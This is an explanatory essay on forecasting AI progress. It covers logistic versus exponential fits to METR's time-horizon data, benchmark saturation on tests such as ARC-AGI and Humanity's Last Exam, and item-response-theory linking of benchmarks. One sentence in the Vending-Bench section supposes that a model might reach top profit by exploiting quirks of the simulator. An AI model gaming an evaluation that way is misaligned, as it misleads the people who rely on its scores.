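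Fitting a logistic curve to these scores therefore estimates how the test's makers spread the difficulty of their tasks. The curve's upper limit is the test's maximum score, so it can't be used to estimate a limit on capability. The curve can still help predict when scores will reach, say, 90%, because knowing the limit leaves only two of its three parameters to estimate. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that such forecasts become reliable once the data pass a third of the limit. They would consider trusting it only if independent evidence establishes the limit, and even then the forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric. A benchmark's curve will be symmetric only if the test has about as many very hard tasks as very easy ones.

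### Two curves through METR's data

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the time horizon as a measure without such a ceiling. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which amounts to fitting an exponential curve to the time horizon itself.

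METR had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) challenged this with METR's own data on 15 models that were state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Ge and colleagues fitted a three-parameter logistic curve, which put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared in February 2026.

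They then proposed a second model, which treats the time horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning, and "reasoning" is the boost from training it to think at length before answering. Each follows its own logistic curve, and the reasoning curve applies only to models with that training. The fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, larger models and more data drove progress until their returns faded, and reasoning became the main driver after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Once the gains from reasoning fade too, progress will stall unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

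Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average squared distance between each curve and METR's estimates. The middle column shows what each procedure was meant to match.

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Time horizons | 27.37 |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | Success on tasks | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of time horizons | 339.93 |
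| Base × reasoning, both splines (flexible piecewise curves) | Success on tasks | 511.80 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | Success on tasks | 2,874.67 |

The single logistic curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only model that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising that error. The model in the last row includes METR's exponential as a special case, with γ₂ close to zero, so it could not have done worse than the exponential if they had fitted both by the same criterion. Its error is more than eight times the exponential's, so the ranking is poor evidence about whether growth is exponential or logistic.

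Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fitting criteria differ, and they note that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it and that their own models have more parameters. They also say that the idea of multiplying the two technologies needs much more validation, and that two components leave out other causes of progress. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and write that data alone can't rule out either possibility. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in the abstract they still disclaim any rigorous forecast and call for better ways to evaluate forecasts of AI progress.

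METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. The first is that it fits poorly because growth in time horizons has shown no sign of slowing. This is not quite right, since a logistic curve with a high enough limit fits past exponential growth as well as an exponential does. The second, much stronger reason is that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in them can "yield wildly different asymptotes", or upper limits. But this uncertainty also weakens the case for extending the exponential a long way. If the limit were ten times the current level, time horizons would now be only about 10% below the exponential, and METR's chart would look much the same.

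### How staggered S-curves can look exponential

The paper's best theoretical argument is that as one technology approaches its limit, the next is in its steepest phase, so overall progress continues. Modis describes such cascades of products and technologies as common. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gives the example of the air speed record, which rose through several generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation, ramjets, topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Anyone who predicted a plateau from the limits of the current engine would have been wrong for decades, and right only once ramjets reached their limit.

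Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this process, in which capability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. With three equally steep technologies, capability first grows at three times the rate of a single technology. The rate drops to about twice that of a single technology after the first midpoint and about the same as a single technology after the second. Growth stops after the third. An observer before the last midpoint would see rapid growth and no ceiling.

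But in this simplified model the growth rate can only fall. On a logarithmic chart the curve bends downwards from the start, while METR's data have, if anything, bent upwards since 2024. The theorem doesn't cover the model Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, in which growth can speed up because the reasoning factor starts at 1 and rises only later. The theorem shows that a series of S-curves can hide a coming plateau, but it doesn't reproduce the pattern the paper sets out to explain.

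### Raw time or its logarithm

METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, while the single logistic curve is fitted to the time horizon itself. This choice determines which models most influence the fit, because least-squares fitting minimises the sum of the squared errors and so gives more influence to models whose errors can be large. The table shows the effect of missing three time horizons by the same 20%.

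| Time horizon | 20% error | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 0.0004 | 0.033 |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 1 | 0.033 |
| 137 minutes | 27 minutes | 751 | 0.033 |

The last row is GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. In a fit to raw time, GPT-5 counts about 750 times as much as a model with a five-minute horizon, and models from 2019 and 2020 hardly count. In effect, Ge and colleagues fitted three parameters to the last few of their 15 points.

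An August 2025 post in *tdko's Shortform* lists METR's time horizons for three of these late models: 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 (July) and 137 minutes for GPT-5 (August). The fitted inflection point of 6 June falls between o3 and Grok 4. On a logarithmic scale, though, going from 92 to 137 minutes in under four months is a doubling time of about six and a half months, slightly faster than METR's long-run trend. The estimates are also uncertain. Kwa and colleagues put o3 at around 110 minutes, a revision of about 20%, and changing one of the last few points by that much can move a raw-time fit considerably.

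The logarithm is the better choice because errors in time horizons are roughly proportional to the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying all the time horizons by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope.

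A logarithmic time scale can also distort the curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human working time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved at a constant pace would pass quickly through the easy stretch and then appear to slow down. A forecaster could mistake this slowdown for the approach of an upper limit, when it comes only from the relation between human time and AI difficulty.

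### The curves against later measurements

A logistic curve is at half its upper limit at its inflection point. Ge and colleagues' single logistic curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, when the longest measured time horizon was between o3's 92 minutes and Grok 4's 110, so the curve must level off between three and four hours. METR had already published a higher figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the next model after their data end. Its list of updates shows that it added the model on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on their paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's time horizon as about five hours.

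Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model, but even the lower end is above the curve's limit. The measurements aren't strictly comparable, since the paper used METR's original set of tasks and the Opus 4.6 estimate used a larger one. But when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 older models on the larger set, most results fell within the original confidence intervals, so the change of tasks can't explain a gap this large.

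The two-part model took longer to test, because its projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026. A time horizon that started at GPT-5's and doubled every seven months would have reached roughly seven hours by then. Both components would have been past their midpoints, so neither could have doubled again. The model's eventual limit is therefore at most about 28 hours.

By November the best models had passed this as well. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new set of much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the exact level is uncertain, but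 a plateau at the predicted time would still have been hard to miss.

METR's earlier tasks could easily have produced a false plateau. From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but any set of tasks has a longest task, so results that stalled near 16 hours would have reflected only the limit of the task set.

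The trend also covers only some kinds of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that exponential growth has continued on tasks whose results a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own research, its staff judged none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that time horizons on the companies' own work are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart, and that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October. This is a serious objection to treating METR's trend as a measure of general AI ability, but it doesn't support the logistic curves, which Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's software tasks and which failed on tasks of that kind.

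### Whether to draw the bend

This failure doesn't settle the broader argument about exponentials and S-curves. People who favour S-curves point out that nothing grows exponentially for ever, so an exponential forecast will eventually be wrong, and it lets the forecaster avoid saying when. Someone who has to state an upper limit and a midpoint, even with wide ranges, has to think about what the growth depends on and how much of it is left. Readers also make expensive plans based on charts that show no upper limit. Modis considers a logistic curve justified when something multiplies while competing for a limited resource, as a species does in its habitat. AI development plausibly fits that description, since it needs chips, electricity and money.

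Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but denies that the curve shows when. Year after year, the forecasts in his essay put the bend at the present. United Nations projections repeatedly had falling birth rates levelling off in countries where they went on falling. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, but it kept growing. The forecasters were right that the trends had to end, but they couldn't determine when from past data. S-curves tend to put the bend near the present, which made their forecasts worse than a simple extrapolation.

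Alexander's point is more useful for forecasts over a few doublings, where an exponential and an S-curve differ little unless the limit is close. Over longer periods, the S-curve advocates have the stronger case, provided they get the limit from a source other than the fit. An exponential with a stated end date, or several S-curves with limits far apart, would satisfy both sides, but a single fitted S-curve would satisfy neither because it gives a precise date that the data don't support.

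Alexander recommends Lindy's law to forecasters who know nothing about a trend's causes. It is the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. A trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. Counting from 2019, AI's rapid progress has lasted seven years, so it has a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within the next two years and a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more.

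These figures depend heavily on the starting date. Alexander applies the rule to the time since the trend last changed shape, and METR's data suggest that growth sped up in 2024. If the current trend began then, it is only two years old, and the chance of a change within the next two years rises from 22% to 50%. Lindy's law also does not predict whether the next change will speed growth up, as the last one did, or slow it down.

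Both sides agree that knowledge of the underlying process is better than any of these rules. In the logistic equation, this would mean measuring the resistance to growth directly instead of inferring it from a slight slowdown in the curve. METR attempted this at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and found no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

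Knowing what drives growth can also support a forecast of a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised figures for 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed the increase to reinforcement learning, a method of training models by trial and error, whose share of computing budgets had been small enough to grow very fast. That share can't keep growing at the same rate once it is sizable, so the essay expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time in METR's November update, 3.6 months, is still almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not yet appeared. If growth does slow, developers' spending on reinforcement learning will help show whether the essay's explanation was right.

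## What replaces a saturated benchmark

When the best models cluster near the top of a benchmark, most people who follow it move to a harder one. The makers of the new benchmark want it to last, so they look for tasks that current models fail, which makes the first scores low whatever the models can do. In April 2025, the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on two versions of its puzzles. The model scored 53% on the older version and under 3% on the newer one. A chart of the best score on "the current ARC test" would have shown a steep drop that month, even though the model hadn't changed.

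### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in early 2025. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, before submitting it. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Human experts reviewed those and chose the final set.

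The models used in the screening scored below 10% on the finished exam, but above zero, because a model can answer the same question differently on another try. If six models each have a one-in-five chance of getting a certain kind of question right, all six will fail 26% of such questions (0.8⁶) on a single attempt. Those questions pass the screening, and each model will later answer about a fifth of them correctly. The exam's makers wrote that the low scores were by design and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

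Screening also puts the models used for it at a disadvantage. For example, two equally good models, A and B, might both solve 400 of 1,000 candidate questions, each solve another 200 that the other can't, and both fail the last 200, so that each scores 60%. If the benchmark's makers remove every question that A solves, A scores 0% on the remaining 400 and B scores 50%. Screening with several models narrows this gap, because the remaining questions are harder for every model, but doesn't eliminate it. The first model released after the screening may therefore seem much more capable than earlier ones when it only solves different questions.

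A question with a wrong answer in the key will nearly always pass the screen, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had contained such an error, nearly all of those 3,500 faulty questions would have passed, making up more than a quarter of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The reviewers would have had to catch almost all of them to keep the highest achievable score near 100%. A low first score on a screened test could therefore reflect errors in the key as well as the models' limitations, which is less of a concern with an ordinary test.

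### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize announced on 24 March 2025, keeps this format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, announced on 25 March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the goal as well as the rules, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

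| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20% (2020) | 90.5% (December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 99.9% (September 2026) |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 91.25% score on ARC-AGI-2 won a contest for systems that run offline. The previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. Systems can now score well on ARC-AGI-3 even with modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open-source model that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard with a single graphics card.

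When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score among leading models was 0.37%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. Claude Opus 5 later raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder. On 3 September, just over five months after the launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9%. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels.

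The score depends on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The 99.9% score came from a setup that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already shown this effect in July with GPT-5.6. In September, the benchmark was therefore nearly exhausted under one setup but had more than a third of its scale left under the other. A trendline that mixes the two setups can jump by 37 points without any new model.

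### Whether benchmarks saturate faster than before

AI systems took about six years to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-1, at most 20 months on ARC-AGI-2 and five months on ARC-AGI-3. Sequences like this underlie the common claim that each new benchmark saturates faster than the last. Skuse makes this claim about mathematics in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, writing that the odds that a new test will last a year are "shrinking fast".

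The next table checks it on five benchmarks with known dates. The last column shows the gain in logits between the two scores, divided by the time between them. Using logits partly adjusts for tests that started at different levels.

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Later score | Months | Logits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | 5% | 94.8%, September 2024 | 42 | 1.7 |
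| GSM8K | October 2021 | 55% | 92%, March 2023 | 17 | 1.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | 91.67%, November 2025 | 24 | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | 2% | 94%, September 2026 | 22 | 3.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% | 99.9%, September 2026 | 5 | 28 |

MATH has problems from high-school competitions, and GSM8K has school word problems that take two to eight steps. They came out in the same year, and models improved on them at almost the same rate in logits, but MATH lasted two and a half times as long because its problems were harder to begin with. Skuse says GSM8K lasted just over two years, but GPT-4, which scored the 92%, came out only 17 months after GSM8K did. The column of months shows no steady downward trend until the last row.

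The logit column is better evidence of a speed-up, since the two newest tests have much higher rates than the other three. Repairs to FrontierMath explain little of this. If a third of the original problems were impossible to pass, its rate falls only from 3.6 to about 3.4. The figure for ARC-AGI-3 is much less reliable. Both scores are at the extreme ends of the scale, where a fraction of a point changes the logit value a lot, and the standard setup would give 14 instead of 28. Its games also resemble one another more than the questions in a mixed science test do, so one improvement, such as remembering earlier reasoning, can raise the score on nearly all of them.

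Without an agreed definition of saturation, estimates of when a benchmark saturated can also differ by many months. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, dates the saturation of GPQA to the winter of 2025, but the index of Akhtar and colleagues already rated it highly saturated at 87.7%, and Vals AI retired it only after scores had passed 95%.

The worst problem is that the list leaves out benchmarks that haven't saturated yet. Suppose half of all benchmarks last six months and half last four years, and that this never changes. At the end of 2026, a list of saturated benchmarks would include both kinds among those released in 2020, with an average life of 27 months. Among those released in 2025, it could include only the short-lived kind, with an average life of six months. Benchmarks would seem to be saturating much faster, even though nothing had changed. The list also leaves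 out benchmarks that nobody worked on, whose scores may have stayed low for years.

A fair test would count how many of all the benchmarks released in a given year, including the forgotten ones, had saturated 12 months later. Without that count, the ARC and FrontierMath results are reasonable evidence that models now get through hard tests faster than in 2021, but they don't show how fast benchmark lifetimes are shrinking.

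### Fresh questions

Some benchmarks replace their questions regularly instead of making one big jump in difficulty. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. The benchmark's makers found that the scores of DeepSeek's coding models dropped sharply on problems from September 2023 onwards, which suggests that the models had seen some of the older ones.

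Using new contest problems each year deals with contamination, but the score is still a percentage. The new problems are about as hard as last year's, so a model that masters the format will get nearly all of them right. If the benchmark's makers choose harder problems to prevent this, a change in score can come from a change in the models or in the difficulty of the questions.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six new problems each year. Skuse reports that Google's systems solved four problems in 2024 and that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five in 2025. The raw score leaves out most of the progress, which was in the conditions the systems worked under. In 2024, people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and one system took three days over its share. In 2025, the models read the problems in ordinary English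 and kept to the contest's time limits.

### Ratings from votes

Chatbot Arena, a public website, avoids an answer key altogether. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings much like those of chess players, with the predicted chance that model A beats model B given by

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

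where R is a model's rating. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. The ratings have no maximum, and each new model only has to be compared with existing ones.

But votes have a ceiling too, because they depend on whether people can see a difference. Suppose that 80% of requests are so easy that users can't tell two models' answers apart and vote at random. On the other 20%, the better model wins nine times out of ten. It then wins 58% of all votes, a lead of 56 rating points. If it improves enough to win all the hard requests, its share rises only to 60% and its lead to 70 points. No further improvement can increase its lead over that opponent unless users start asking harder questions.

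Users' votes also depend on style. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd. An upward trend in these ratings shows that users prefer the newer models, which may or may not be better at difficult work.

### Simulated profit

In Vending-Bench, by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business. It begins with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock from suppliers by email and sets prices. The score is the business's final value. In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, while a person who tried the task scored $844. A score in dollars has a true zero and no fixed maximum, and running the business for simulated months tests whether the model can avoid ruinous mistakes.

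The simulation still limits the profit. Its programmers decide how many customers come and how they respond to prices, so there is a maximum profit, even if nobody knows exactly what it is. For a second version, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in a year. As models approach the maximum, their scores will bunch together, as percentage scores do near 100%, and a model may get there by exploiting quirks of the simulator that no real shop has.

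An AI agent running a real business has no simulator to exploit. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points to Andon Café, which an AI agent owns and operates. But the café's income depends on its location and the time of year as well as on the agent, and nobody can rerun the same year with a newer model.

### Unsolved research problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that no human has answered. It reached 50 problems in July 2026. Mathematicians proposed them, and an editorial board sorted them into four levels of importance, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough".

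Answers are hard to grade when nobody knows the correct one. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, every problem comes with a program that can check a proposed solution. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can't feasibly search every possible grid, but it can check a proposed one in moments. Because a program must be able to check the solutions, the benchmark favours problems whose solution is a concrete object or algorithm and leaves out a great deal of important mathematics.

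Epoch AI retires a problem once someone solves it, because a later solution would no longer be a discovery. It therefore keeps a running count of solutions at each level instead of reporting percentage scores for individual models. Epoch AI argues that a fixed list of problems gives these successes a "denominator", since a few famous results don't show how many comparable problems AI failed to solve.

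The count of solved problems has an unknown upper limit. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties but can't confirm that no such object exists. From rough guesses about each problem, Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% can't be solved by finding such an object. On a list of 50, between 30 and 45 would then be solvable, and as models solve more of these, impossible problems will make up a growing share of the rest. If the count stops growing at 35, it could mean that the models can't solve the remaining solvable problems or that there are none left.

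Revisions also affect a benchmark's record of progress. The benchmark's changelog shows that Epoch AI had removed five problems because of flaws by mid-September. Two had checking programs that would not reliably have recognised a correct solution. Epoch AI removed another, the subject of its *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, because it later judged the problem not notable enough. That judgement may well be right, but problems tend to look easier once someone has solved them, and removing them for that reason makes progress look slower than it was.

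It can also be hard to decide whether AI should get credit for a solution. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic credited the solution to a team of three people and Claude. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. Anyone forecasting how many problems AI will solve by some date has to specify whether joint solutions count.

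*FrontierMath Erdős*, a sister benchmark, still reports its score as a percentage. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website devoted to the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Accepting either outcome removes much of the doubt about whether the problems can be solved. The best of the five models they tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, or 3%. This leaves a lot of room for improvement, but one more solved problem would raise the score by half.

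### What solved tasks still reveal

A model that answers every question correctly also leaves a transcript of its reasoning, messages and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether these transcripts still separate strong models from weak ones.

The researchers recreated benchmark saturation using past models. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They counted a task as saturated if the three best models of the older group all solved it. From these tasks, they kept only the transcripts with correct answers, so that success itself carried no information. They then measured each model's ability on the remaining, harder tasks and tested how well the transcripts of the saturated tasks predicted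 it.

In the best method, another language model read two correct transcripts of the same task and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used these comparisons among older models, whose abilities were already known, to measure how strongly the judgments reflect real differences in ability. They then used that relation to estimate how capable the new models were.

Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this cut the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, compared with 1.01 for scoring transcripts one at a time and 0.86 for counting features such as length and hedging words. The useful information was mostly in the reasoning. Hiding it multiplied the error by roughly three or more in coding, cybersecurity and science.

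The factor of 5.3 somewhat overstates the method's advantage because the baseline assumes no progress. It predicts that every new model will be exactly as able as the average older one, and a forecaster who added the usual half-year's gain would probably beat it too. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 0.5 units on the study's ability scale, or 0.4 in coding. The best coding model in the sample improved by about 0.25 units from the first half of 2025 to the second, and by 0.8 in the following half-year. The method can therefore detect a large improvement between generations but could miss a small one.

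It was also much more reliable in some fields than in others. Its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps with tools, but not in science or mathematics. In one published example, the judge chose a physics answer because it included a derivation, but failed to detect a mistake in that derivation.

The method's most serious failure was with the first reasoning models, in early 2025. Judges calibrated on older models underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, and hiding the reasoning text only about halved the squared error. A forecaster would most want a warning from a saturated test when a new kind of model arrives, but here the look of a transcript was no longer a reliable guide to the model's ability. The method held up when new models were stronger than the old ones but not of a new kind.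 In coding, with reasoning hidden, it beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

### How much saturation matters

Burnham is less worried about saturation than many forecasters. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham argues that even a benchmark that models solve on the day it comes out is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of what AI can do with a measured result. GPQA took two years to saturate, even with the arrival of reasoning models. And as long as people want a task done that a model still fails at after half a day of trying, someone can build a new benchmark from it.

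This is useful for measuring what AI can do today but less useful for forecasting, because a test that is already saturated at release provides only one data point and no trend.

Tom Adamczewski, a senior research engineer at Epoch AI, prefers benchmarks whose difficulty can grow within one format. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, asks a model to rebuild an existing program so that it produces the same output. The model gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run as often as needed, but not the source code. Programs can range from a utility of a few dozen lines to software with tens of millions. It is still hard to stay ahead of models, which could already do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. The largest program they had definitely rebuilt by then was a text converter of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed, without data, would take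 an unassisted engineer several weeks.

MirrorCode delays saturation by several orders of magnitude, but only for work where the requirements are exact and the model can check every detail of its program against the original. Ordinary jobs rarely meet these conditions.

Building such tests is slow and running them is expensive. Preparing a benchmark can take six months, longer than ARC-AGI-3 lasted. One run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at medium effort or above cost about $17,000 to $48,000, and the full budget for one model on the 68 Erdős problems is $20,400. Adamczewski expects spending to keep up, because knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI improves. He also estimates, very roughly, that AI already doubles the speed of building benchmarks. Burnham also suggests publishing small trial versions early and dropping those that models solve immediately. This would save work but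 produce more and shorter records, which would make forecasting harder.

Adamczewski takes a second objection more seriously, that high scores have repeatedly meant less in practice than people expected. Adamczewski would have predicted far larger economic effects than followed if told in 2020 that AI would correctly answer half the questions on a test like GPQA. GDPval's name and its tasks from real occupations raised similar expectations, but each task comes with all the necessary documents and requires only a single file as output. Burnham replies that a high score on GDPval is sound evidence that AI can do self-contained tasks of that kind, and that people were wrong to infer more from it.

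The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. It uses real projects from a freelancing site, and people judge whether a client would have accepted the result. When Burnham and Adamczewski spoke, GDPval was close to saturation, but the Remote Labor Index was far from it, and graders could reject some submissions at a glance. Burnham expects more such benchmarks, with human judges and week-long projects. He accepts that they will cost more and that nobody will be able to run them on every new model the day it appears.

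## Putting old and new benchmarks on one scale

Scores on a new benchmark can't be compared directly with scores on the one it replaces, because 50% on the new test doesn't mean the same as 50% on the old one. Results from models tested on both can show how the two sets of scores relate. For example, o3's scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI gave a rough idea of how much harder the second was. Linking combines many such comparisons to place models and benchmarks on one numerical scale.

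Exam boards use item response theory to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each student an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty. Ho and colleagues applied this to AI in their "Rosetta Stone" paper of December 2025. They treated each benchmark as one item, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date.

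### The equation

The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability score, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic curve from the first section, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable one should score higher. If all slopes were equal, this would be the Chatbot Arena formula with a benchmark in place of the opposing model.

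A benchmark's slope is steep when its tasks are all about equally hard and shallow when their difficulty varies widely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty on the index, where GPT-5 has 150 points. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more. WeirdML can therefore track progress for longer, but it distinguishes similar models less clearly.

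### Linking two tests

Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 1, and A's difficulty is 0. One model scores 88% on A and 12% on B. The logit of 88% is 2, so the model's capability is 2. The logit of 12% is −2, so B's difficulty is two units higher than the model's capability, or 4. A later model takes only B and scores 50%, so its capability is also 4. On A it would score σ(4), or 98%.

| Model | Capability | Score on A | Score on B |
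|---|---|---|---|
| Took both tests | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Took only B | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 50% |
| Later still, took only B | 6 | 99.8% (predicted) | 88% |

The last two models are easy to tell apart on B, but they differ by less than two points on A, so A alone could hardly have separated them. Because one model took both tests, we can express the difference on B in A's units.

Errors in an answer key distort the link between benchmarks. If faulty questions had limited scores on A to 95%, a score of 88% would put the first model 2.5 units above A instead of 2, and B's difficulty would be 4.5. The index corrects for such errors where it can. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate of the old FrontierMath at 43% for Tiers 1–3, so the index treats 57% as the maximum score and counts a score of 40% as 70%. If some of those errors never lowered a model's score, the true maximum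 was higher and the correction overrates the models that took the old version. The index also rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero.

### Why something has to be fixed

With real data, nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

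On its own, the equation has infinitely many equally good solutions. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves α(C − D) unchanged. The scores therefore don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by fixing the difficulty of WinoGrande, the old test of everyday reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. Using a different benchmark as the reference changed their results very little.

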